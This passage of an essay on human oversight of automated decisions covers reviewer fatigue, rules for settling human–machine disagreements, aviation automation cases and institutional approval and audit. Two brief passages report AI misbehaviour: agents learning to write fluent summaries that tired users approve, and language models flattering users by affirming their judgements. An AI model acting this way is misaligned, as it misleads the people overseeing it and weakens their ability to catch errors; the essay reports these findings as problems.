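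This figure may overstate how well screeners would find a real bomb. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the planted images, and estimated that 34% looked wrong in some way. For example, the threat might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of those of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since most of the images looked realistic. An office that plants errors should ask its reviewers afterwards which ones they recognised as fake, and leave those out of the score.

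### Breaks, rotation and manual practice

None of these features helps much if the reviewer is exhausted or has forgotten how to do the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. The user has to pursue a goal while following a fast stream of steps and approving risky actions. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who approves anything fluent also teaches the agent to produce fluent summaries that are easy to approve.

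Under the proposed remedies, developers would add friction at important moments and decide which actions need approval and which the agent can group for a single review. Organisations would monitor how people review, train them, manage their hours, and ensure that nobody checks work they benefit from. In practice, they would enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and have them practise regularly without the AI.

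This is a position paper and tests none of these proposals. The case for manual practice depends on how much skill people lose, and the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on that. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference shows that the job is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. They also recommend applying several remedies together, but the experiment on AI plans suggests that two sensible prompts may work no better than one.

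Manual practice need not reduce output much. Suppose the clerk with 400 minutes a day and 40 files needs 25 minutes to decide a file without the machine. If the clerk works by hand one day in ten, they finish 376 files in ten days instead of 400, a loss of 6%. The office can run the machine on the files decided by hand without showing the clerk its answers, and then compare its answers with the clerk's. It should settle any disagreements before the decisions take effect, because claimants shouldn't suffer for mistakes the clerk makes while practicing.

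Monitoring reviewers is harder to justify. Software could track whether they take less time while approving just as often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people adjust their behaviour to whatever an employer measures, that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data against staff.

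### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must report each override may let a wrong decision stand if they don't expect to have a good explanation for changing it. An obvious fix is to ask reviewers for a reason whether they accept the decision or override it.

Requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement removes the extra burden on reviewers who disagree, and it may also make people look at the case before they agree. The finding that a question about assumptions reduced overreliance gives the idea some indirect support, but it doesn't show how the rule would work in an office. If each note takes two minutes, 40 notes take 80 minutes, a fifth of the clerk's day. Reviewers under pressure will soon paste in a standard sentence. A better rule would require them to name one fact from the original documents that supports the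 decision. The office could apply it to serious cases and a random sample of the rest, as long as the same rule applies to both agreement and disagreement.

### The temptation to do the job again

Reviewers also need a job they can understand and bear to do. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 82 student answers that an AI had already marked, and 20 minutes to check them, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They later considered other approaches, such as looking for students the AI had wrongly failed, or checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

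The kind of error also affected how participants felt. One who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away. Another in the same group tried to keep AI errors from failing students and had a better experience. Reviewers who prefer one kind of correction may well make more corrections of that kind, so an office should count errors in each direction separately.

The participants then designed their own screens. Some removed the "accept" button for individual answers because it tempted them to regrade everything. Others separated finding errors from fixing them or put borderline fails in their own area, and one group wanted a board for sharing odd answers with colleagues. The researchers combined these ideas with a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, can be mastered, allows autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. They produced a list of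 twelve points for designers to consider, including a clear role, feedback on the effect of interventions, and a link to the people affected.

Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers found, so their study is evidence of what reviewers want, but not of whether it works. Some of the wishes conflict with other aims. Regrading an answer from scratch is tedious, but it provides the independent judgement that other designs are meant to obtain. A screen with no "accept" button suits spot checks, but the British regulator's draft guidance expects meaningful involvement in every decision. Some participants wanted the AI to look and talk like a colleague, which the researchers note may increase bias. Even so, dull work affects accuracy too. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override the machine just to feel needed.

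### What to measure before claiming that review works

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. An organisation therefore can't rely on a published result to show that its own review works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check. The organisation can use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists. Or it can test empirically whether people find and correct errors in that setting, but this requires staff who know how to run such studies.

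The right test of human review depends on what the organisation claims the review achieves. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. If reviewers only have to take over when the system fails, the organisation can run drills and time how long reviewers take to notice the failure and resume the work safely. If it claims that reviewers catch errors, it must know what share they catch of each important type. If it claims that person and machine together perform better than either alone, it also needs to know how accurate each is alone on comparable cases and how many correct decisions reviewers reversed.

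To compare two review designs, the organisation should assign cases to them at random. If it hopes a new design will raise the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%, it needs about 385 errors under each design for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard. If the machine is right 95% of the time, each design needs about 7,700 cases, which would take ten clerks who each handle 40 files a day nearly four weeks. The number rises if results vary a lot between clerks. A national agency can manage this, but a small council would have to rely on planted errors or pool its cases with others.

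Results should also report how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference in staffing needs.

The test should also last for months and include the end of long shifts. The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether people learn to click through a forcing step once it becomes routine.

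## Who has the last word when person and machine disagree

However well an organisation designs its review, people and machines will still disagree, so someone has to set a rule in advance for whose decision takes effect. Even when there is no dispute, that rule influences how hard the reviewer works and whether people are willing to use the machine.

### Six possible rules

The simplest rule lets the person override the machine freely. An organisation can also require a reason, limit how much the person can change the machine's decision, or send the dispute to someone else. Under the strictest rules, the person may stop the machine but not relax its limits, or must defer to it in an emergency people have defined beforehand.

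| Rule | What people keep | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Full power over the case | Bad overrides take effect as easily as good ones |
| Override with reasons | The same power, plus a record that others can check | Extra work for whoever disagrees |
| Bounded adjustment | Some influence on every case | Large machine errors stay large |
| A second person decides disputes | Human authority, shared between two people | Staff time and delay |
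| Right to stop, but not to relax a limit | Power to prevent an action | Harm if stopping is dangerous or the limit is wrong |
| Machine priority in defined emergencies | Power to define the emergency and revoke the rule | Nobody may be able to correct a false alarm in time |

Letting reviewers override the machine freely gives them the most formal power but doesn't ensure that they use it. In Catalonia, a tool called RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff can validate or change its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. These figures don't show how many of the tool's errors staff accept, because many of the agreements may be about prisoners it rates as low-risk.

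Sending disputes to a second person can work well. In the earlier override example, the reviewer corrected 25 of the machine's 50 errors but reversed 38 correct decisions, which left 63 errors. Suppose a second person decides only the 63 disputed cases and gets 80% of them right. About 38 errors then remain, compared with 50 for the machine alone and 63 with a free override. The second person needs to be right in just over 60% of the disputes to beat the machine alone.

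Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so 80% may be too high. The second person should judge the file without knowing which answer came from the machine. Even then, the 25 errors that the first reviewer missed will remain, because nobody disputed them.

Letting people stop a machine but not loosen its limits suits tasks where stopping is clearly safer. For example, a hospital might let a nurse stop an infusion pump but not raise the dose above a fixed maximum. This rule suits benefit claims less well, because a cautious official who halts a payment may leave the claimant unable to pay the rent.

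### Letting people adjust the answer slightly

The case for bounded adjustment rests mainly on people's dislike of algorithms they can't change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

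Only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Both groups were more accurate than those who could not change the forecasts, because more of their members used the model.

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by 10 percentiles, 71% when they could move them by 5, and 68% when they could move them by 2. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose it.

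In a third experiment, people tried one method, learned how large their errors were and then chose a method for another round. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. People who left the model's forecasts alone had an average error of 18.2, so there is no clear sign that small adjustments improved them. The comparison is less reliable because people chose their own methods, but groups offered limited adjustments also did better overall than groups offered unlimited ones.

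Participants were about as satisfied with bounded adjustment as with unlimited adjustment. Two percentiles of freedom may therefore be enough to keep staff happy, but if people accept almost no control as willingly as a lot, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have effective control. If the model's forecast is off by 40 percentiles, someone who can move it by only 10 still leaves an error of at least 30. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

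A limit on the size of a reviewer's change can't be applied to yes-or-no decisions. For these, an office could let reviewers reverse decisions on their own when the score is close to the threshold, and send all other disagreements to a second person. A clerk who sees a payslip that contradicts the software would then still have a way to correct a large error.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same task and model with 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants chose whether to get each set of forecasts from the model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts raised this share by 7 percentage points.

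Participants who could adjust the forecasts changed 63% of them, and accuracy fell slightly. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without. Participants changed the worst forecasts less often and by smaller amounts, adjusting 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others.

This is understandable, because the participants saw only the facts that the model had used. They had no more basis than the model for predicting that a student would do far worse than those facts suggested, and they never found out which forecasts had been wrong. The experiment is good evidence against relying on reviewers to catch a model's worst errors when they have no other information, but we can learn little from it about a clerk who can telephone the claimant.

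The two studies seem to disagree about accuracy because they compare adjustment with different alternatives. Dietvorst's participants could abandon the model for their own much worse forecasts, and being allowed to adjust it kept many of them from doing so. Sele and Chugunova's participants had to start from a forecast that was as good as the model's, so any adjustment moved them away from it. An organisation that can adopt an accurate model outright shouldn't expect adjustments to improve its forecasts unless staff have information the model lacks. If staff or customers can refuse to use the model, letting them adjust it slightly may be well worth the loss of accuracy.

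### Authority as a reason to make an effort

Who has the right to decide may also affect how hard people look for the answer. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents a mathematical model of an organisation that must give the final decision to either an employee or an AI. The employee's preferences differ slightly from the organisation's. For instance, a lorry driver may prefer a route through a friend's town.

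In this model, the AI finds the organisation's favourite option with probability *r*. The employee finds their own favourite with probability *e*, which depends on their effort. If only one of them finds an option, the organisation uses it. If both do, the organisation uses the option found by whichever has authority.

An employee with authority can always gain a chance of getting the option they like best by putting in effort, whereas if the AI has authority, the employee's effort makes a difference only if the AI finds nothing. Employees therefore work at least as hard with authority as without it, and in both cases they work less as the AI improves.

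As an invented example, suppose the organisation gains 100 from its own favourite and 80 from the employee's. The employee values their own favourite at 0.8 and the organisation's at half as much, and their effort costs them *e*²/2. They will then choose *e* = 0.8(1 − 0.5*r*) if they have authority and *e* = 0.8(1 − *r*) if they don't. The organisation's average gain is

80*e* + 100*r*(1 − *e*) if the employee decides, and

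100*r* + 80*e*(1 − *r*) if the AI decides.

| How often the AI finds an option | *e* with authority | *e* without authority | Gain if the employee decides | Gain if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | – | 64.0 | – |
| 20% | 72% | 64% | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| 60% | 56% | 32% | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| 70% | 52% | 24% | 75.2 | 75.8 |

If an AI succeeds 60% of the time, the organisation does slightly better when the employee has the last word, even though the organisation prefers the AI's choices. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time, the organisation does slightly better when the AI decides. An AI that succeeds only 20% of the time is worse than having no AI, because it discourages more work from the employee than it replaces.

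Athey and colleagues show that an organisation may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best available. It may even want an "antagonistic" AI, which makes choices the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to avoid them. A benefits agency would struggle to defend this, because claimants would suffer from the AI's bad choices whenever the clerk found nothing better.

The model gives a reason for human authority that doesn't depend on people having better judgement. It is only a theory, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters behaved roughly as it predicts, spending less time on each application when they had the better of two imperfect AIs. The model also leaves out an important danger, because its AI sometimes finds nothing or picks a less useful option but never confidently recommends a disaster. The risk of such an error is another reason to let a person decide, provided the person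 can recognise it.

### Stopping, choosing and working together

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify systems by how a person's answers can change the result. In computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, a program may pause and put a question to an "oracle", an outside source of answers. They treat the person as the oracle. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and the power to halt the program doesn't count.

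A route planner can illustrate three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route, which the driver can accept or reject. The planner makes no real query to the driver, so mathematically its output is a function that doesn't depend on the driver. In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes and the driver's choice is final. This is a "many-one reduction", in which the program makes one real query and then stops. In involved interaction, a "Turing reduction", the program can keep making queries and calculating further after each answer. For example, the driver might use the planner to settle the destination first, then the stops, then the type of road.

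The difference between the last two is partly practical. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,048,576 routes. The planner could in theory list them all for the driver to choose from, but nobody could use such a list. For a complex decision, a person who takes part earlier can therefore have much more influence than one who only chooses at the end. Early involvement may also prevent some disagreements, whereas the six rules deal with disagreements only after they arise.

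Chiodo and colleagues use a fatal crash in March 2018 to show how weak trivial monitoring can be. An Uber employee at the wheel of a self-driving test car was supposed to brake or take over if something went wrong. The software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but repeatedly misclassified them, and it warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, whose right to stop the car was useful only while they watched the road constantly.

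Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible. They find that the questions and answers make the process easier to explain, but that mixing human and machine contributions makes it harder to say who caused a bad result. Their classification also describes what a person could change, which may be far more than that person actually changes. They argue that SCHUFA's credit scoring had slipped from endpoint action into trivial monitoring, and that more interaction could have prevented this. They don't test that claim, and a tired clerk can click through many questions without thinking about them.

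### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether a pilot may exceed a limit. In normal operation, an Airbus with computerised controls won't bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed its load limits, no matter how far the pilot moves the stick. If Boeing's 777 banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overcome this with more force.

A hard limit removes one of the pilot's options but can make others easier to use. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without judging how much the wings can bear. The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may reasonably prefer a damaged aircraft to a crash. It is hard to tell from accident records which approach is better, because the two makers' aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training.

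Hard limits also depend on good data. If an Airbus's computers lose reliable information, they switch to modes with fewer protections. This is sensible, since a limit based on a false reading could cause a crash. But it gives pilots more authority just when the situation is confusing, after long periods in which they rarely needed it.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates between aircraft to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

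*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, BFU, reconstructs the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. The air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

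The Tupolev crew had some reason to trust the controller, who repeated the instruction and seemed to know about the other aircraft. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The controller was working alone at two workstations and didn't know what TCAS had advised. BFU blamed the accident on the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS, but also on poor staffing and incomplete, partly contradictory rules.

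TCAS deserved priority because it was coordinating both aircraft, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure. The Tupolev might have descended safely if the Boeing had stayed level, but the Boeing was also descending, following a TCAS instruction that depended on the Tupolev climbing. When a machine coordinates several people, one person's override can make another's correct action dangerous.

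In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. The UN's aviation body, ICAO, changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, a guide based on the ICAO rules, tells pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise.

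Many pilots still don't comply. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, describe a study of radar data from nine million flight hours, in which crews followed only 38% of TCAS instructions. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the instruction, but crews still flew almost a third of the manoeuvres incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that the study could not directly determine whether this made flying less safe.

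Pilots' own reports were more favourable. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and IATA, summarises a survey in which 3,800 pilots said they had not followed 15% of instructions, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing, but BFU concluded that darkness and the speed of approach made it impossible to avoid the collision by sight.

A manufacturer can build the rule into the aircraft. Airbus has added autopilot functions that help crews follow TCAS instructions, and 50 Sky Shades reports that the A380 and A350 can fly the manoeuvre without pilot action. This should reduce wrong responses, but a false instruction could also take effect before anyone has thought about it.

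### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The automatic ground-collision system in the American F-16 takes control when the jet is about to fly into the ground, rolls the wings level and climbs. The design largely confines the machine's power over the jet to a few seconds.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version, ranks the requirements for such systems: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot, then avoid a crash. If the system can't verify its sensor data, it switches itself off, because a wrong manoeuvre could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If it can't be sure that a collision is imminent, it does nothing.

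This ranking makes sense because pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them, and a system can't save anybody when it is off. Unexpected manoeuvres can also distract or disorient a pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts preventing false warnings above recovering the aircraft. The recovery manoeuvre must also allow the pilot to intervene.

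The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That count depends on judging what would have happened without the system, but some cases leave little doubt. In one, described by Jackman (2016) in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, the pilot had passed out. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no accidents of this kind for more than eight years after the system was installed.

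Pilots lose almost no useful control under this arrangement, because the system intervenes only when the danger is so close that a pilot who was aware of it should already have acted. An unconscious pilot could not have acted at all.

### Too much authority on one sensor

The software that pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX lacked several of these safeguards. It was supposed to make the aircraft handle more like older 737s in certain conditions, but it relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. On the two flights that crashed, killing 346 people, that sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

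Pilots could counter each push with a switch on the control wheel, but the software could start again seconds later. They could also cut the power to the motor it used. The day before the first crash, another crew did this on the same aircraft and landed safely. The crew in the second crash also cut the power, but couldn't move the backup wheel by hand because, at the speed they were flying, the air pressed too hard on the tail. They had the formal authority to stop the software, but stopping it didn't give them back effective control of the aircraft.

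Boeing hadn't told pilots about the software before the first crash. The revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't push harder than pilots can counter by pulling back. These changes limit what the software can do when its data may be wrong. The fighter's designers had taken the same precaution by making their system switch itself off when it can't verify its data.

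### Does machine priority end human sovereignty?

Critics can object that a right to decide is worth little if it disappears when lives are at stake. The pilot must then obey the machine, which is what human control was supposed to prevent. Exceptions may also spread. Once people accept that a machine should overrule a pilot, a manager could call a backlog of claims an emergency and let a machine overrule clerks too.

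The usual argument is that people stay in charge even when a machine wins a dispute, because they chose the rule that lets it win and can revoke that rule. After Überlingen, people who had studied the evidence decided that pilots should follow TCAS instead of the controller. They were in a better position to make that choice in advance than a crew with 36 seconds left. If TCAS proved unreliable, the institutions that made the rule could reverse it.

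This is a good reply for TCAS, but not for every system with priority over people. The pilots of the 737 MAX couldn't have accepted a rule they didn't know existed. Passengers had no say in it either, which is why the public needs some part in choosing such rules. The power to revoke a rule can also come too late. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash, in March 2019, more than four months after the first. An organisation may also be unable to revoke a rule in practice because nobody on its staff can still do the work without the machine.

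Giving the machine priority is easiest to defend when people have only seconds to act, the emergency is precisely defined, and control returns to them soon afterwards. The people bound by the rule should know about it and practise for it. Few office decisions are this urgent, but a bank's software may need to block a suspicious card payment before anyone can look at it. The customer can then confirm the payment and have the block lifted, so a person still has the last word after a short delay.

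When a clerk disagrees with the machine about a benefit claim, the agency usually has at least a few hours, and often days, for a second person to look at the evidence. Making the clerk defer to the machine would save some staff time, but the agency couldn't justify it by pointing to pilots who had less than a minute.

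## Human control over goals, rules and appeals

When pilots follow a collision-avoidance system against a controller's instruction, they obey a rule that people made in advance. A benefits agency could also exercise more of its authority by making rules in advance. People would give up some control over individual decisions and take more control over what the system optimises, where the agency may use it, how it is tested and how claimants can challenge it. This is institutional oversight, in which organisations and public bodies control the system instead of leaving that to people who review individual cases.

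One argument for the change is that people are bad at judging when to step in. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the machine least when its advice would help most. Himmelreich thinks decision makers who know this should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. That makes sense only where the machine is better. Odysseus also chose which danger to guard against and had a crew to untie him afterwards, and an agency that requires its clerks to defer likewise needs people to choose which cases the rule covers and to lift it if it stops working.

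Their work forms a cycle.

| Stage | What people decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as a good result | Public argument about values |
| Approval | Whether to use a machine for this task | Test results for the machine and its reviewers |
| Limits | Which cases and actions the machine may not handle | Power to enforce the limits |
| Monitoring | Whether the results match the goal | Data on outcomes, and staff who report problems |
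| Appeal | Whether one person's result was wrong | New evidence and power to change the result |
| Revision or withdrawal | Whether to change the goal, the rules or the system | A way to do the work without the machine |

### A choice no school-assignment program can make

Innerarity (2024), in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, separates political questions, which people can settle only by value judgements, from technical questions about how to reach a goal already chosen. Whether New York's schools should prioritise families' preferences or social mix is a political question.

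Suppose 200 pupils, half from better-off families and half from poorer ones, apply to two schools with 100 places each. School A is the first choice of 80 better-off and 40 poorer pupils, and the rest prefer school B. At most 180 pupils can get their first choice, because 120 want the 100 places at A.

| Plan | Pupils who get their first choice | Better-off pupils at A | Better-off pupils at B |
|---|---|---|---|
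| A turns away 20 poorer pupils | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| A turns away 20 better-off pupils | 180 | 60 | 40 |
| Both schools take equal numbers from each group | 160 | 50 | 50 |

A program can find these plans and discard any that do worse on both counts, but a person has to decide how much social mix is worth. Moving from the second plan to the third means that one fewer child gets their first choice for each percentage point by which the gap between the schools narrows. The program will pick the third plan if the city values a point at more than one first choice, and the second if less. More data about the pupils won't reveal the right value. Even the first two plans are not equally good for everyone, because different children miss out.

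The city could try to infer the value from families' behaviour, but Innerarity objects that such data show what people want, not what they would want to want after reflection, and that knowing individual preferences doesn't amount to collective authorisation. He concludes that algorithmic governance can be democratic only when the people have expressly authorised its goals and procedures, and that these must always remain open to political revision. New York reopened one such choice in 2018, when it approved a plan for a Brooklyn district that ended academic selection for its middle schools and gave priority for 52% of places to pupils who were poor, homeless or learning English.

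Delegating decisions to an automated system can be a form of control if people set the system's goal and can change it later. For example, a city might use an algorithm to assign school places, publish the weight it gives to social mix, and be able to change that weight the next year. That city may control school places better than one whose officials place each child by hand according to unstated priorities, but only while it can inspect the results and take the task back.

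Express authorisation is a demanding standard. No parliament votes on every threshold, yet a threshold can determine how many honest people come under suspicion. Innerarity accepts that people may also disagree politically about which kind of optimisation is good enough, so political and technical questions are hard to separate. A workable rule might be that a choice needs political approval if changing it would shift losses from one group to another.

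Goals are also hard to state completely. An agency that tells its software to find fraud may forget to specify that an honest mistake on a form is not fraud. The agency can't list every such exception in advance, but it doesn't have to if complaints reveal the missing ones and someone can then change the goal. These corrections help later claimants more than the first ones, who are harmed before anyone notices the omission. But if the rules change often, families can't plan around them.

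### Approval before use

Green proposes a two-stage process for high-stakes government algorithms. The agency first writes a report justifying its use of the algorithm. It then publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves.

In the report, the agency must first check for "red lines", uses that neither better accuracy nor human review could make acceptable. Green notes that many scholars and campaigners put facial recognition and predictive policing in this group. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development.

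| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Where the table has "mainly or only people", the algorithm may help if rigorous research shows a benefit. Where it has "mainly or only the algorithm", Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. The bail study supports that warning, because the judges had only one goal and most still did worse than the algorithm.

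An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must test the combination before adopting it. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would use the system. The agency would also keep monitoring after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green found no policy in 2022 that required testing people and algorithms together before use.

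For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments that want to use surveillance technology to report on its proposed uses, effects and governance. The City Council discusses the report in public and then approves or rejects the plan. State and federal agencies could instead follow the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

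Green's process requires evidence from anyone who wants to introduce an algorithm but not from the officials who make the decisions now. If officials get 20% of 10,000 yearly cases wrong and a machine would get 10% wrong, a year of testing would mean 1,000 avoidable errors. In response to a similar worry, Green says that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping the status quo, because other reforms are possible. It would still be fairer to make the agency publish the error rate of its existing process in the same report.

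A council can also approve systems out of routine, since councillors with a long agenda and a technical report are under some of the same pressure as a clerk with 60 files. One remedy is to let every approval expire after, say, two years, so that a system stops instead of continuing to run if the council pays no attention to it. A useful system might then lapse by accident. Renewals can also become routine, so the council should hear from someone whose job is to argue against them.

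### Whose reasons the system follows

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that machines would kill without anyone being responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended the idea to other systems, such as self-driving cars, and set two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, people must always be able to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

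Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a car that brakes for a pedestrian by itself could meet both. A benefits system could fail the first condition even if a clerk approved every case. Suppose an agency introduces software to stop organised fraud, but the software mostly flags parents who send in forms late. The software is then responding to lateness rather than to fraud, which was the agency's reason for using it. A limit, such as a rule that late paperwork alone never stops a payment, can bring the software closer to that reason.

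Tracing requires an identifiable person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect that person to be able to understand the system's abilities and effects, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible. The captain of the *John S. McCain* was easy to identify, but didn't know that the ship's navigation system was running without safeguards.

The tracking condition has a gap, because it refers to the reasons of those who design and deploy a system, not of those it affects. If a ministry wants to be harsh, software that carries out that wish can meet the condition. A defender of the theory could answer that harshness for its own sake is not a relevant moral reason. But then someone has to judge which reasons are relevant, and for a public system that is one of Innerarity's political questions.

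### Organised distrust

Monitoring requires people who are willing to look for problems. Laux wants to build distrust into the oversight of AI by assuming that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust democracies because elections, courts and divided powers are designed on the assumption that officials may fail them.

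Laux derives six principles from this. Agencies should justify their oversight, preferably with tests, and make it transparent. Auditors should serve limited terms, groups should take important decisions, and no oversight body should have unlimited powers. People harmed by poor oversight should be able to seek redress, in court if necessary.

These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a developer to get a lenient audit by promising repeat business, but each new auditor has to learn the system. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence.

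Laux points out that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements. Suppose each member of a group is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Two members agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4%, and disagree in the other 32%. A majority vote of three is right in about 90% of cases. The gain will be smaller if all three have seen the same misleading score, because their errors won't be independent. Two people can still be enough when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If police may act on a facial match only when two officers confirm it, officers with the same accuracy and independent errors would wrongly confirm 4% of false matches, compared with 20% for one officer, but they would also reject more true matches.

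In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, Innerarity (2024) describes audits of algorithms as one way for the people to exercise sovereignty. He wants independent oversight to start before harm occurs, because large companies can easily pay fines and the damage is often hard to undo. He also wants to keep the option of stopping or rejecting a technology altogether. He includes companies' own ethics committees among the possible supervisory bodies, but given Laux's worry about incentives, such a committee shouldn't have the final say on its employer's product.

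Staff who handle individual cases may notice something odd before auditors do, because auditors mostly see totals. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers and to the people their decisions affect. Banks draws on research which finds that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through dealings with other people, so on this account a reviewer's skill is not fixed.

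A confident risk score may weaken relationships between professionals if they stop asking colleagues for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that flattered them. This finding may not apply to risk scores, which don't flatter users. Banks advises professionals to maintain their relationships with one another even when these involve conflict, and developers to study workplaces instead of just consulting individual experts. Professionals can also help select and repair data and monitor the models. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines what judges could contribute to overseeing AI used in courts.

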